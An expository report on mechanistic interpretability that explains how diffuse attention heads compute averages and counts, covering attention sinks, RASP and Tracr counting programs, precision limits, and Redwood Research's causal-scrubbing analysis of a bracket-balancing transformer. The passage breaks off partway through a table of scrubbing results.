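# Attention heads that average and count, and when diffuse attention can be explained

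## How an attention head computes an average

The transformer is the neural-network design behind almost all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Attention heads, small components that work in parallel within each layer, carry information from one position to another. For every position, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, and people studying a head usually start by plotting these weights. Some heads put nearly all their weight on one or two tokens, such as the previous word or the verb that an object belongs to, and their plots are often easy to interpret. Others spread their weight over a whole passage, which is called diffuse attention, and their plots are hard to interpret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithm a trained network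 runs, have nevertheless explained some diffuse heads in detail. In those cases the head computes a mean, and a later part of the network uses the mean as a frequency or a count.

### From scores to a mean

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described attention in a form that makes the averaging easy to see. They call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The heads in a layer add their outputs independently. An MLP, a feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately, so only the heads can move information between positions.

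A head has two separable parts. The QK circuit compares the vector at the receiving position with the vector at each available position and produces a score *s* for each. (In models that generate text from left to right, the available positions are the current one and those before it.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to one. The OV circuit turns the vector at position *i* into a value vector vᵢ, which is what the head would write if that token had all the weight. The head's output is then

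output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

So every head, even a sharp one, computes a weighted mean. If all the scores are equal, each weight is 1/n and the output is the ordinary mean of the value vectors. This special case is called uniform attention, and it is easy to build. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), which constructs transformers by hand to evaluate counting formulas, sets the query and key matrices to zero, which makes every score zero.

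In the first layer, a value vector depends only on the token and perhaps its position. In later layers, it may also contain much of the surrounding context, so saying that a head averages the values explains little. This report therefore uses "averaging head" only for a head whose output is close to a fixed weighted mean of vectors that depend only on the attended tokens.

The weights in such a mean need not be equal. Suppose a token's score depends only on its type (its vocabulary entry). Let wₜ be the exponential of the score for type *t*, and let fₜ be that type's share of the sequence. The output is then the sum of fₜwₜvₜ over all types, divided by the sum of fₜwₜ. It still depends only on the frequencies, but some types have more weight than others.

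Fixed averages by token type describe a model's attention heads very well early in training, but only partly by the end. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged each head's attention from one token type to another over a body of text, then replaced the head's actual output with the output these averages predict. Early in training, the replacement did not change the loss on real text in three Pythia models (open models, here with 160 million to 12 billion parameters). A gap in loss appeared around the time the models acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, and widened as training continued.

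### Proportions without counts

Take the sequence A B B D, and let the value vectors be one-hot, which means that each token type has a coordinate of its own: A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 1). Uniform attention gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4, and the output is

¼(1, 0, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 0) + ¼(0, 0, 1) = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4)

This is the frequency vector of the sequence. It doesn't contain the order of the tokens or their counts. In the doubled sequence A A B B B B D D, each token has a weight of 1/8, and the output is (2/8, 4/8, 2/8), the same vector as before. An MLP of any size that receives only this output cannot distinguish two Bs from four.

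Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved the general version. A transformer without positional encodings, which mark each token's position, gives identical outputs for any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportion, however many layers it has. Such a network cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of *a*s, though it can decide whether there are more *a*s than *b*s, which depends only on proportions.

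Researchers counting objects in photographs had met the same problem. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) compares a picture of one cat with a picture of two. In the second picture, softmax attention splits its weight between the cats, so the average represents a single cat again. The paper cites earlier evidence that the obvious fix, using weights that need not sum to one, did not help with counting in practice.

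The exact theorem does not apply to language models, because they have positional encodings and because each position receives only the tokens up to its own. But Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses!* that a count should not depend on the order of the tokens, so a model whose internals do depend on order has to learn from data to ignore it. Small differences are also hard to detect, since one token among *n* shifts a mean by about 1/*n*. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, two strings of ones, one of them a digit longer, and compared the final vectors at the last token. At around fifty digits, the difference was already near machine precision. This result comes from a whole network with many heads, so the averaging in any single head is only part of the cause.

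The network can recover a count from an average if it has access to the sequence length. For example, if B makes up half of four tokens, it occurs twice. The network can also use a reference token that occurs exactly once, such as the BOS token that many models place at the beginning of every sequence. If BOS has its own coordinate, in front of the other three, uniform attention over A B B D yields (1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 1/5), and the doubled sequence yields (1/9, 2/9, 4/9, 2/9). The ratio of the B coordinate to the BOS coordinate is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so a later layer that can invert the BOS share can recover the count. The reference token needs a direction that the other tokens don't share. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) notes that a direction shared by all tokens always has weight one in the average, so it carries no information about the number of tokens.

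### Sinks, and how to measure spread

In large models, the BOS token also acts as an attention sink, which complicates any measurement of how diffuse a head is. A head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does, and a sink is a token, usually the first, that absorbs the weight the head does not place on other tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found almost 80% of all attention on BOS for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They also found that BOS had the smallest value vector of all the tokens in a Gemma 7B head that responds to apostrophes. Weight on a token with such a small value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

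*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out the algebra. If the sink has weight a₀ and a value vector close to zero, then

output ≈ (1 − a₀) × (weighted mean over the other tokens)

The sink scales the mean by 1 − a₀, a factor that carries some information about length. If the sink's score equals every other token's, the factor is 4/5 for A B B D and 8/9 for the doubled sequence, so the two outputs differ in size. If the sink's score is much higher, the factor is nearly proportional to *n* until the other tokens' combined weight exceeds the sink's. Over that range, the head's output behaves like a sum, which carries information about counts.

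Some models instead have a learnable sink, an extra score in the softmax that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports trying this, but the first token remained the dominant sink in several heads, and the final design left out the extra score.

Researchers commonly measure spread by entropy, which is −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ). It is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when attention is uniform. The effective number of tokens is easier to picture:

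effective number = 1 / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The reciprocal of the sum of squared attention weights runs from 1, when all the attention goes to a single token, to *n*, when it is spread evenly over *n* tokens. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) calls this the participation ratio. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) uses the sum of squares instead, and calls routing diffuse when that sum shrinks like 1/*n* as the number of tokens grows. This is a sensible criterion because a diffuse head should keep spreading its attention as the text gets longer.

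| Pattern | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 on one token, 0.01 on each of nine others | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 on each of ten tokens | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.5 on BOS, 0.005 on each of 100 others | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| The same pattern without BOS, rescaled to sum to one | 4.61 | 100 |

In the third row, the head attends to about four tokens by its effective number, although it gives a hundred tokens exactly equal weight. A head that averages the whole text can therefore look sharp if the sink is included in the measurement. Including the sink also lowers the measured entropy in real models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

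### Why flat patterns are hard to read

Researchers usually interpret a head by naming the token it attends to most. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this systematically for BERT, an early transformer that processes a whole passage at once. For each word, they treated the other word that a head weighted most as that head's prediction, and compared the predictions of all 144 heads with grammatical annotations. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy.

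The recipe is of little use for the broad heads that Clark and colleagues found, especially in the lower layers. These heads typically put at most 10% of their weight on any one word, and the paper described their output as roughly a bag of vectors for the sentence. Clark and colleagues suggested a purpose for one broad pattern. In the last layer, attention from the special token at the start of the passage had an entropy of 3.89 nats, as much as an even spread over about 49 tokens. BERT's training used that token's vector to judge whether two pieces of text belonged together, a task that would call for a summary of the whole input.

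If a hundred tokens each have 1% of the weight, the identity of the top one hardly matters. The head's output depends on the weighted sum of the value vectors, which a plot of the attention weights doesn't show. Two opposite value vectors with equal weights cancel. If nearly all the value vectors are close to zero, a head with perfectly uniform attention may carry information about only one kind of token. A uniform head has the same attention pattern regardless of the text, so everything it contributes has to come from the OV circuit.

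Better statistics help somewhat. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures the length of each weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. *Contribution Weights* also accounts for whether a token's value points the same way as the head's output. With the first token excluded, this lowers the entropy for LLaMA-8B from 2.61 to 2.27, so most of the spread remains.

A diffuse pattern may also combine several different patterns. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a replacement for an attention layer, built from many simple features that could each draw on a combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They present this result as preliminary. If it holds up, one head can do parts of several jobs, and its average pattern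 might look diffuse only because those jobs overlap, in which case no single mean would explain the head.

### What an explanation has to supply

A flat attention pattern is thus a starting point at best. To explain a head as computing an average, researchers have to show how the QK circuit produces the flat weights and on which inputs the weights stay flat. They also have to identify what the value vectors contain, since the head averages those vectors, and which later component uses the mean, since a mean that nothing uses explains no behaviour. Finally, they have to change the mean and check that the network's output changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general case for such interventions, treating attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need confirmation from experiments such as ablation, in which the experimenter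 disables a component.

A recent case from OpenAI has all four. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, and studied how one of them chooses between closing a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero and constant keys, so its attention is uniform. Its value detects open brackets, and the head writes the mean of this detector to one coordinate of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth. A head in layer 4 uses that coordinate as its query and has a strong attention sink. Its attention stays on the sink unless the coordinate is large, in which case attention moves to the other tokens and the head's output favours the double bracket.

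By the algebra above, the coordinate holds the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens, not the depth, so the model should make predictable errors. Unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the mean and produce a double bracket where a single one is correct. A very long nested list should dilute the mean and produce a single bracket where two are needed. Gao and colleagues tried both attacks, and both caused the predicted errors. The dilution attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar capability, which is some evidence that those models average too.

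The description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that also belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits mainly by fixing every component outside the circuit at its average activation, which they consider an imperfect test. To be fully confident, they would want some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and measures how much the model's performance drops.

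## Counting programs written in RASP and compiled into weights

The OpenAI researchers had to find the averaging in a trained network. Another approach is to write a counting algorithm that a transformer can carry out, so that the role of every head is clear from the start. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a programming language for this purpose, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). To count in RASP, a head attends evenly to several tokens, and an MLP converts one token's share of the attention into a whole-number count.

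### Select, aggregate and elementwise operations

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (numbered from 0). Every intermediate result is either another sequence of the same length or a square grid with a row and a column for each position.

Elementwise operations work on each position separately, for example by adding two sequences or testing whether each token is an *a*. They correspond to the MLPs. Weiss and colleagues place no real restriction on them, because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

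Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a grid that marks each key-query pair meeting the condition. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each position, all the positions that hold the same token. Aggregate takes a grid and a sequence of numbers, and for each position averages the numbers at the positions marked for it. If three positions hold 10, 20 and 30, and the grid marks each position and all those before it, aggregate returns 10, 15 and 20.

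A select and an aggregate together make one attention head. The selection corresponds to the QK circuit, and the numbers to be averaged correspond to the OV circuit. A real head can approximate the selection by giving every selected token the same high score and every other token a strongly negative one, so the softmax divides the weight evenly among the selected tokens. Every RASP head therefore attends uniformly to some set of tokens, which can differ between positions and may contain only one token.

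Even the sequence length has to come from an average. The program selects all positions, sets the value to 1 at position 0 and to 0 everywhere else, and aggregates. With *n* tokens the result is 1/*n*, and an elementwise operation takes the reciprocal to get *n*.

### Selector width

The same trick counts how many positions a given position selects, whatever the selection rule. This number is called the selector width. If each letter of "hello" selects the letters identical to it, the widths are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. These widths solve the histogram task, which is to count how often the token at each position occurs in the whole sequence.

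Suppose a position selects *c* tokens. An average over them alone wouldn't reveal *c*, so the program adds the BOS token to the selection, which makes c + 1 tokens with a weight of 1/(c+1) each. The value is 1 at BOS and 0 at every other token, so the head's output is

x = 1 × 1/(c+1) + c × 0/(c+1) = 1/(c+1)

An MLP then recovers the count:

c = 1/x − 1

Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence §aabbaabb, where § is the BOS token. At each *a*, the head attends equally to § and the four *a*s, so § receives 1/5 of the weight. The reciprocal is 5, and subtracting 1 gives 4, the number of *a*s. The same calculation at each *b* also gives 4.

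Every position attends to §, so it looks like an attention sink in a plot of this head. A typical sink has a value vector close to zero, but § is the only token here with a nonzero value, so the letters affect the output only by taking weight away from it. Weiss and colleagues suggest that separator tokens in trained models may also work this way. Earlier work on BERT had suggested that heads attend to separators when the heads' usual function does not apply.

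Without a BOS token, the program has to use the first ordinary token as its reference, and that token may belong to the selection. In the sequence aabbaa, the head at a *b* attends to the two *b*s and the first *a*, which gets a share of 1/3, and the formula correctly gives 2. At an *a*, the first token is already one of the four selected tokens, so its share is 1/4 and the formula gives 3, one too few. The program corrects this with a second head, which outputs 1 if the first token belongs to the selection and 0 otherwise.

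| Sequence and position | The main head attends to | Share of the first token | 1/x − 1 | Correction | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| §aabbaabb, at an *a* | § and four *a*s | 1/5 | 4 | none needed | 4 |
| aabbaa, at a *b* | the first *a* and two *b*s | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| aabbaa, at an *a* | four *a*s, including the first | 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

At a *b*, the second head selects no positions. RASP returns a default of 0 in that case, but softmax weights must sum to 1. A real head could avoid this problem by always attending to the first token and copying it, and the MLP would then do the comparison.

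Later operations can use the counts to make new selections. In the double-histogram task, a program reports for each token how many distinct tokens, including itself, occur as often as it does. For §aaabbccdef, the answer is 1 at each *a*, 2 at each *b* and *c*, and 3 at *d*, *e* and *f*. The program first computes the ordinary histogram. Then each position selects the first occurrence of every token with the same count as its own, and a second selector width operation counts those occurrences. This second count uses a diffuse head whose selection depends on an earlier diffuse head's output. The rule would be hard to guess from the second head's attention plot alone.

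### What training found

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using as many layers and heads as the RASP programs call for. They used 50,000 training sequences per task, each up to 100 tokens long, and gave the models no hints about the programs. For the histogram with BOS, the best model had one layer and one head, reached 100% test accuracy, and had an attention pattern very similar to the program's. This histogram was the only one of the eight tasks they marked as a full match.

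For the histogram without BOS, models with two heads averaged 99.9% accuracy and models with one head averaged 91.9%. This is consistent with the program, which needs a second head, but models with one head still got most of the counts right, evidently by a different method.

These comparisons cover only the attention patterns. A matching pattern is good evidence for the QK half of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the value vectors single out BOS or that the MLP inverts the share.

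On two other tasks, the trained models differed from the programs in ways that matter for diffuse heads. To reverse a sequence, the program needs the sequence's length, which it computes with a uniform head. The trained model reversed sequences with 99.99% accuracy, but its first head attended more to the last position than to the others.

Sorting gave the opposite result. The program uses selector width to count how many tokens should come before each token, and a second layer moves the tokens to their places. Yet models with only one layer averaged 99.0%, and their attention was fairly uniform. Weiss and colleagues explain this as a bucket sort, a different method from the program's. One head averages over the whole sequence to get the count of each token type, and each position can use those counts to determine which token belongs there. This works because the task had only 100 token types.

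Weiss and colleagues also trained models on sorting, the double histogram and a task that ranks tokens by frequency, with a penalty for any difference between a model's attention and the program's. All three models exceeded 99% accuracy, with attention patterns similar to the compiled ones. A transformer can therefore hold these programs in its weights, but the experiment doesn't show whether training would find them without the penalty.

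### From program to weights

The RASP tools work out how many heads and layers a program needs, but they don't produce the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does. It turns a RASP program into a decoder-only transformer, the type used for most language models, but without layer normalisation. The user fixes the vocabulary and maximum length in advance, so the compiler can list every value an intermediate result might take. It translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select–aggregate pair into a head. Every variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of the other variables.

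Tracr compiles selector width into one attention layer and one MLP layer. By default, selected tokens score 100 and unselected tokens score 0, so an unselected token gets only e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one. For selector width, BOS also scores 100, so it gets the same weight as each selected token. In other programs, Tracr can give BOS a score of 50. BOS then gets nearly all the weight if no tokens are selected and almost none otherwise, so it is an attention sink by design.

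The MLP has to compute 1/*x* − 1, but its units can't divide. It can still produce the right outputs because *x* has only a few possible values. If the input has at most three tokens after BOS, *x* must be 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, and the MLP needs to map those to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its first layer sorts *x* into buckets around the possible values, and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket, which gives a step function that matches 1/*x* − 1 at each possible value of *x*.

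Lindner and colleagues use this in a program that sorts distinct numbers. One head attends to BOS and all the smaller tokens, the MLP turns the share of attention on BOS into a rank, and a head in the next layer uses the rank to move each token to its place. We know exactly what the diffuse head in this model does, because the compiler put it there. Lindner and colleagues propose using such models to test interpretability tools, since a tool that misses the mechanism in a compiled model has clearly failed. They consider passing this test a minimum requirement, because compiled models are much tidier than trained ones.

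A compiled model shows that some set of weights can implement a program, but training may arrive at different weights. Lindner and colleagues found signs of this when they compressed the residual stream of their compiled models. They trained a single projection matrix, kept all the other weights frozen, and penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Even this very restricted training seems to have changed how the model represented a count. The compiled model stored the rank with a separate dimension for each possible value, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

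Trained models can also differ from RASP programs in how they handle length. RASP programs for copying a string, swapping the two letters it is made of or reversing it are only a few lines long and work at any length. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) trained small transformers on these tasks with strings from a narrow range of lengths, such as 31 to 40 letters. On longer strings, the error rate quickly approached 100%. In copying and swapping, the output was usually correct but stopped too early. The reversing model got even the beginning wrong, but it had only one layer and the RASP program needs two, so the comparison is not quite fair. None of these tasks involves counting tokens, but the results show that having a short program for a task does not guarantee that a trained model will behave like the program.

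Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They compared seven theories' predictions about what transformers can do with experimental results on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy, and the latter often rest on hand-made constructions.

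### How close neighbouring counts are

Even if training does find the reciprocal readout, the readout gets harder as the count grows. Adding one more selected token changes the BOS share by

1/(c+1) − 1/(c+2) = 1/((c+1)(c+2))

| Count *c* | BOS share for *c* | BOS share for c + 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0833 | 1/132 ≈ 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.00990 | 0.00980 | 1/10,302 ≈ 0.000097 |

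The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the count. An MLP that has to raise its output by 1 across that gap needs an average slope of 132 at a count of 10 and more than 10,000 at a count of 100. A larger value vector for BOS would widen the gap but enlarge the shares by the same factor, so the gap would still be 1/(c+2) of the share, or about 1% at a count of 100.

Whether this matters depends on the precision of the numbers. Language models often run in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, with finer spacing for smaller numbers. If the BOS share is stored alone in one coordinate of the residual stream, and the head computes it exactly before rounding, neighbouring counts stay distinct up to about 180. If the share is instead added to something of size 1 to 2, precision runs out much sooner. The shares for counts of 10 and 11 then differ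 by slightly less than the spacing, and those for 100 and 101 differ by about an eightieth of it, so 100 and 101 would almost always round to the same number.

Imperfect selection causes another error. Suppose *m* unselected tokens score lower than the selected tokens by Δ. Each still gets e^(−Δ) times the weight of a selected token, so the readout gives c + m × e^(−Δ) instead of *c*. With 10,000 unselected tokens, Δ has to exceed about 9.9 to keep the error below half a count. Tracr's margin of 100 is ample, but a trained head has to learn its margin. Because a trained head's scores are bounded, the unselected tokens will outweigh the selected ones in a long enough text.

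Barbero and colleagues proved a related limit for whole networks in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the effect of position fades with distance and all the vectors stay bounded, the network's final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. The last token is the same in both, so any difference must come from attention. But the weight on the extra token tends to zero, and so does the total change in the weights on all the others. The same argument applies to each later layer. At finite precision, the model therefore cannot distinguish the two sequences at some length, and it gives the wrong count for at least one of them.

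The theorem does not specify that length. The figure of around fifty digits for Gemma 7B came from strings of identical digits. Barbero and colleagues found that the difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. When they asked the model to copy a long string of ones, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

They also asked Gemini 1.5, a large Google model, to count ones. For strings of about 100 ones or more, the model was quite likely to answer exactly 100. They suggest that it was estimating the number instead of counting. Limited precision would explain why a model confuses 100 with 101, but not why it answers 100 so often, so patterns learned from text probably contributed.

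The results of Altabaa and colleagues also suggest that precision is only part of the problem. One of their tasks, well suited to averaging, was to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. Small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 tokens solved it at up to 256 tokens, but none of the five pretrained language models tested solved it at 128 tokens without intermediate reasoning. Since the small transformers succeeded, the architecture can't explain why the large models failed.

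### Looking things up

In selector width, a position's own token decides what the position counts. The same head counts *a*s at an *a* and *b*s at a *b*. C-RASP, a later relative of RASP, doesn't allow this. It is the language behind the hand-built uniform heads in *Counting Like Transformers*. A C-RASP program keeps truth values and whole-number counts at each position, and only one operation carries information between positions:

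C(i) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* at which the condition B(j) is true

Each such count becomes a head that attends uniformly over the text so far. To compare the number of ones with the number of zeros, a program needs two counts and a step that compares them. For the histogram task, it can keep a separate count for every token type and pick the count for the current token, so the program's size grows with the vocabulary.

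Altabaa and colleagues proved that this kind of overhead is unavoidable for a task they call query-dependent retrieval. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by a query. Each key is a string of *m* signs (+1 or −1), and every possible key occurs exactly once, so the list has L = 2^m pairs. Each value is a single sign. The query is one of the keys, and the model has to output its value.

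Their proof is a counting argument. At the end of the list, a C-RASP program doesn't yet know the query, so its counts have to contain the answer to every possible query. There are 2^L ways to assign the values, and each needs its own combination of counts, because two assignments with the same counts would lead to the same answer even for a query on which they differ. A program with *s* counts, each between 0 and *L*, has only (L+1)^s combinations. So (L+1)^s must be at least 2^L, which gives

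s ≥ L / log₂(L+1)

A similar argument applies to any transformer with uniform attention. For keys of *m* signs, such a transformer with *D* layers and *p*-bit numbers must have a width of at least 2^m / (D(p+m)). When keys have 20 signs, a C-RASP program needs at least 52,429 counts, and a four-layer uniform transformer with 16-bit numbers needs a width of at least 7,282.

An ordinary softmax head solves the same task with a width of m + 2, which is 22 in this example. It compares the query with each key, and the score is highest where they match. The head in the proof isn't very sharp. It gives at least 41% of the weight to the matching item and the same share to the query's own position, where the value is zero. The remaining items together get at most 17%, which is too little to change the sign of the output.

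In experiments with lists of 4 to 64 items, softmax models reached 100% accuracy in every run. Uniform models with four layers and a width of 256 solved the task for 4 items, but their accuracy for 64 items was about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because 64 counts would fit easily within a width of 256. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that uniform models may also have difficulty learning to imitate retrieval, which seems the more likely cause at this size.

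Earlier work proved that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers can express the same languages. The proof uses uniform averaging to simulate a head by keeping separate counts for every possible query vector, so the simulation is exponentially larger than the original. The new lower bounds show that no construction can avoid this kind of increase in size.

A uniform head is therefore an efficient way to give a later layer a few fixed statistics of the text, such as the share of ones or the number of open brackets. It becomes inefficient when a later token determines which of many items matters, because the average has to preserve all of them. If a model retrieves one item from a long list, its diffuse heads are probably not doing the retrieval, and researchers should look for a head whose attention changes with the query.

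## A bracket classifier whose first head measures the share of open brackets

A string of brackets such as (()()) is balanced if every open bracket has its own close bracket later in the string. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces a method for testing explanations of neural networks. One of its two test cases is a small transformer that classifies bracket strings. Redwood's proposed explanation is that the model's first head measures only the share of brackets that are open. The model therefore seems to manage without counting how many brackets are still open. Keeping that count is the obvious way to check for balance, but a transformer would have to recover it from its attention weights, as the RASP programs do.

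The transformer has three layers with two heads each. It is bidirectional, so each position can attend to tokens on both sides. The input consists of a BEGIN token at position 0, up to 40 brackets and an END token. After the last layer, a classifier uses the vector at position 0 to predict whether the string is balanced.

The researchers tested their explanation on random strings of even length, about 26% of them balanced. The model classified these strings with 99.99% accuracy and an average loss of 0.0003. They left out the tricky strings in the training data, which other models had misclassified and this model also handled less well, so the explanation covers only the easier part of the task.

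### Two tests on a share

Let pᵢ be the share of open brackets in the part of the string that runs from position *i* to the end. A string is balanced exactly when it passes two tests:

- Equal-count test: p₁ = 0.5, so the whole string has as many open brackets as close brackets.
- Horizon test: pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position, so open brackets never outnumber the close brackets available to match them.

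Here are the shares for one balanced and one unbalanced string:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| Share open from here to the end | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Unbalanced string | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Share open from here to the end | 3/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |

The balanced string passes both tests. The unbalanced string passes the equal-count test because it has three brackets of each kind. But it fails the horizon test because two of the three brackets from position 4 to the end are open, a share of 2/3. The bracket at position 4 has no partner.

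Both tests compare a share with 0.5, so a mean is enough. The model doesn't need the length of the string or the number of open brackets, and no later layer has to compute a reciprocal. Precision is also less of a problem than with selector width. In a string of 40 brackets, replacing one open bracket with a close bracket lowers p₁ from 0.5 to 0.475, while going from 20 selected tokens to 21 lowers the BOS share by only about 0.002.

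The model also seems to check whether the first bracket is open. This check is redundant because a string that starts with a close bracket always fails one of the other tests. For example, )(() has two brackets of each kind but fails the horizon test at position 2. The researchers found that the model detects an open first bracket in the same place as equal counts, so they treated the two conditions as one count test.

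### From attention weights to the answer

Head 0.0, the first head in the first layer, measures the share of open brackets. When it attends from an open bracket, the attention score it gives a token doesn't depend on whether that token is an open or a close bracket. The attention pattern therefore depends only on the attending bracket's position and the length of the string. The head spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and all later ones.

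The value vectors depend strongly on the type of bracket and hardly at all on its position. Every open bracket's value vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 with the average for open brackets, and for close brackets the minimum is 0.995. The two averages point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. With an even attention pattern, the head's output at position *i* is therefore close to

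output ≈ pᵢ × v_open + (1 − pᵢ) × v_close

If the two averages were exact opposites, this would simplify to (2pᵢ − 1) × v_open. In the unbalanced string above, the output would be zero at position 1 and one third of v_open at position 4. The sign of 2pᵢ − 1 would show which type of bracket is more common.

This analysis covers only positions with an open bracket, but those are the important ones. From right to left, the share of open brackets can rise above 0.5 only at an open bracket, so the first failure of the horizon test always occurs at one. The combined count test also requires an open bracket at position 1.

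The MLPs in the first two layers then convert the shares into yes-or-no results. At each position they compute whether it passes the horizon test, and at position 1 they also compute the combined count test. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the count result from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 collects the horizon results from all positions, and in practice its attention concentrates on the positions that fail. In this account, only the head that computes the share has diffuse attention.

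The researchers checked this division of labour by measuring how heads 2.0 and 2.1 affected the model's prediction on each string. The results were roughly as expected, with a clear exception for strings that fail only the horizon test. Only head 2.1 should push the prediction on these strings towards "unbalanced", but head 2.0 also did so on about half of them. Head 2.0 must therefore have some information about the horizon test that the explanation leaves out.

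### Swapping activations between strings

Transformers can learn bracket languages with attention patterns that don't match the expected algorithm, so the patterns could not have settled whether the explanation is right. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation by intervening on the model. If the only useful information in head 2.1's output is whether the string passes the horizon test, then its output on one passing string should work just as well as its output on any other. Causal scrubbing makes every such replacement the explanation allows, all at once.

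For the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test and head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test, one run goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference string at random.
2. Choose two other strings with the same equal-count result as the reference. Take head 1.0's output from one and head 2.0's output from the other.
3. Take head 2.1's output from a string with the same horizon result as the reference.
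4. Take everything else that the classifier receives from a random string.
5. Let the classifier make its prediction from this mixture, and compute the loss using the reference string's label.

The model never processes the reference string itself. If the explanation is correct, the mixture contains all the information that matters, so the loss should stay close to the original. If the explanation also covers where a head gets its information, the method applies the same rule recursively to the head's inputs. Testing the full explanation of the bracket classifier combines activations from up to 51 strings in a single prediction.

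Taking activations from other strings has an advantage over the more common practice of setting a component's output to zero or to its average, which Gao and colleagues used for their sparse models. The network may never produce the average vector itself, so later layers may react to it unpredictably. Using the average also removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood Research argues that researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output contains no relevant information about the particular input. Replacing the output with one from a random input tests that claim.

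The score is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / shuffled loss

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when its predictions are randomly reassigned to other strings. It is high, at 4.30, because the model is very confident and shuffling puts many of its predictions on the wrong strings. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and a score near 0% means that they raised it about as much as shuffling the predictions did.

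### What the scores show about the first head

| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced (original model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Predictions shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result, head 2.1 the horizon result | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| High-level claim: as above, but with the combined count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
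| High-level claim, with head 0.0 as the source of the count result | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| High-level claim, with head 0.0 encoding the share in one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| High-level claim, with a separate horizon result from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
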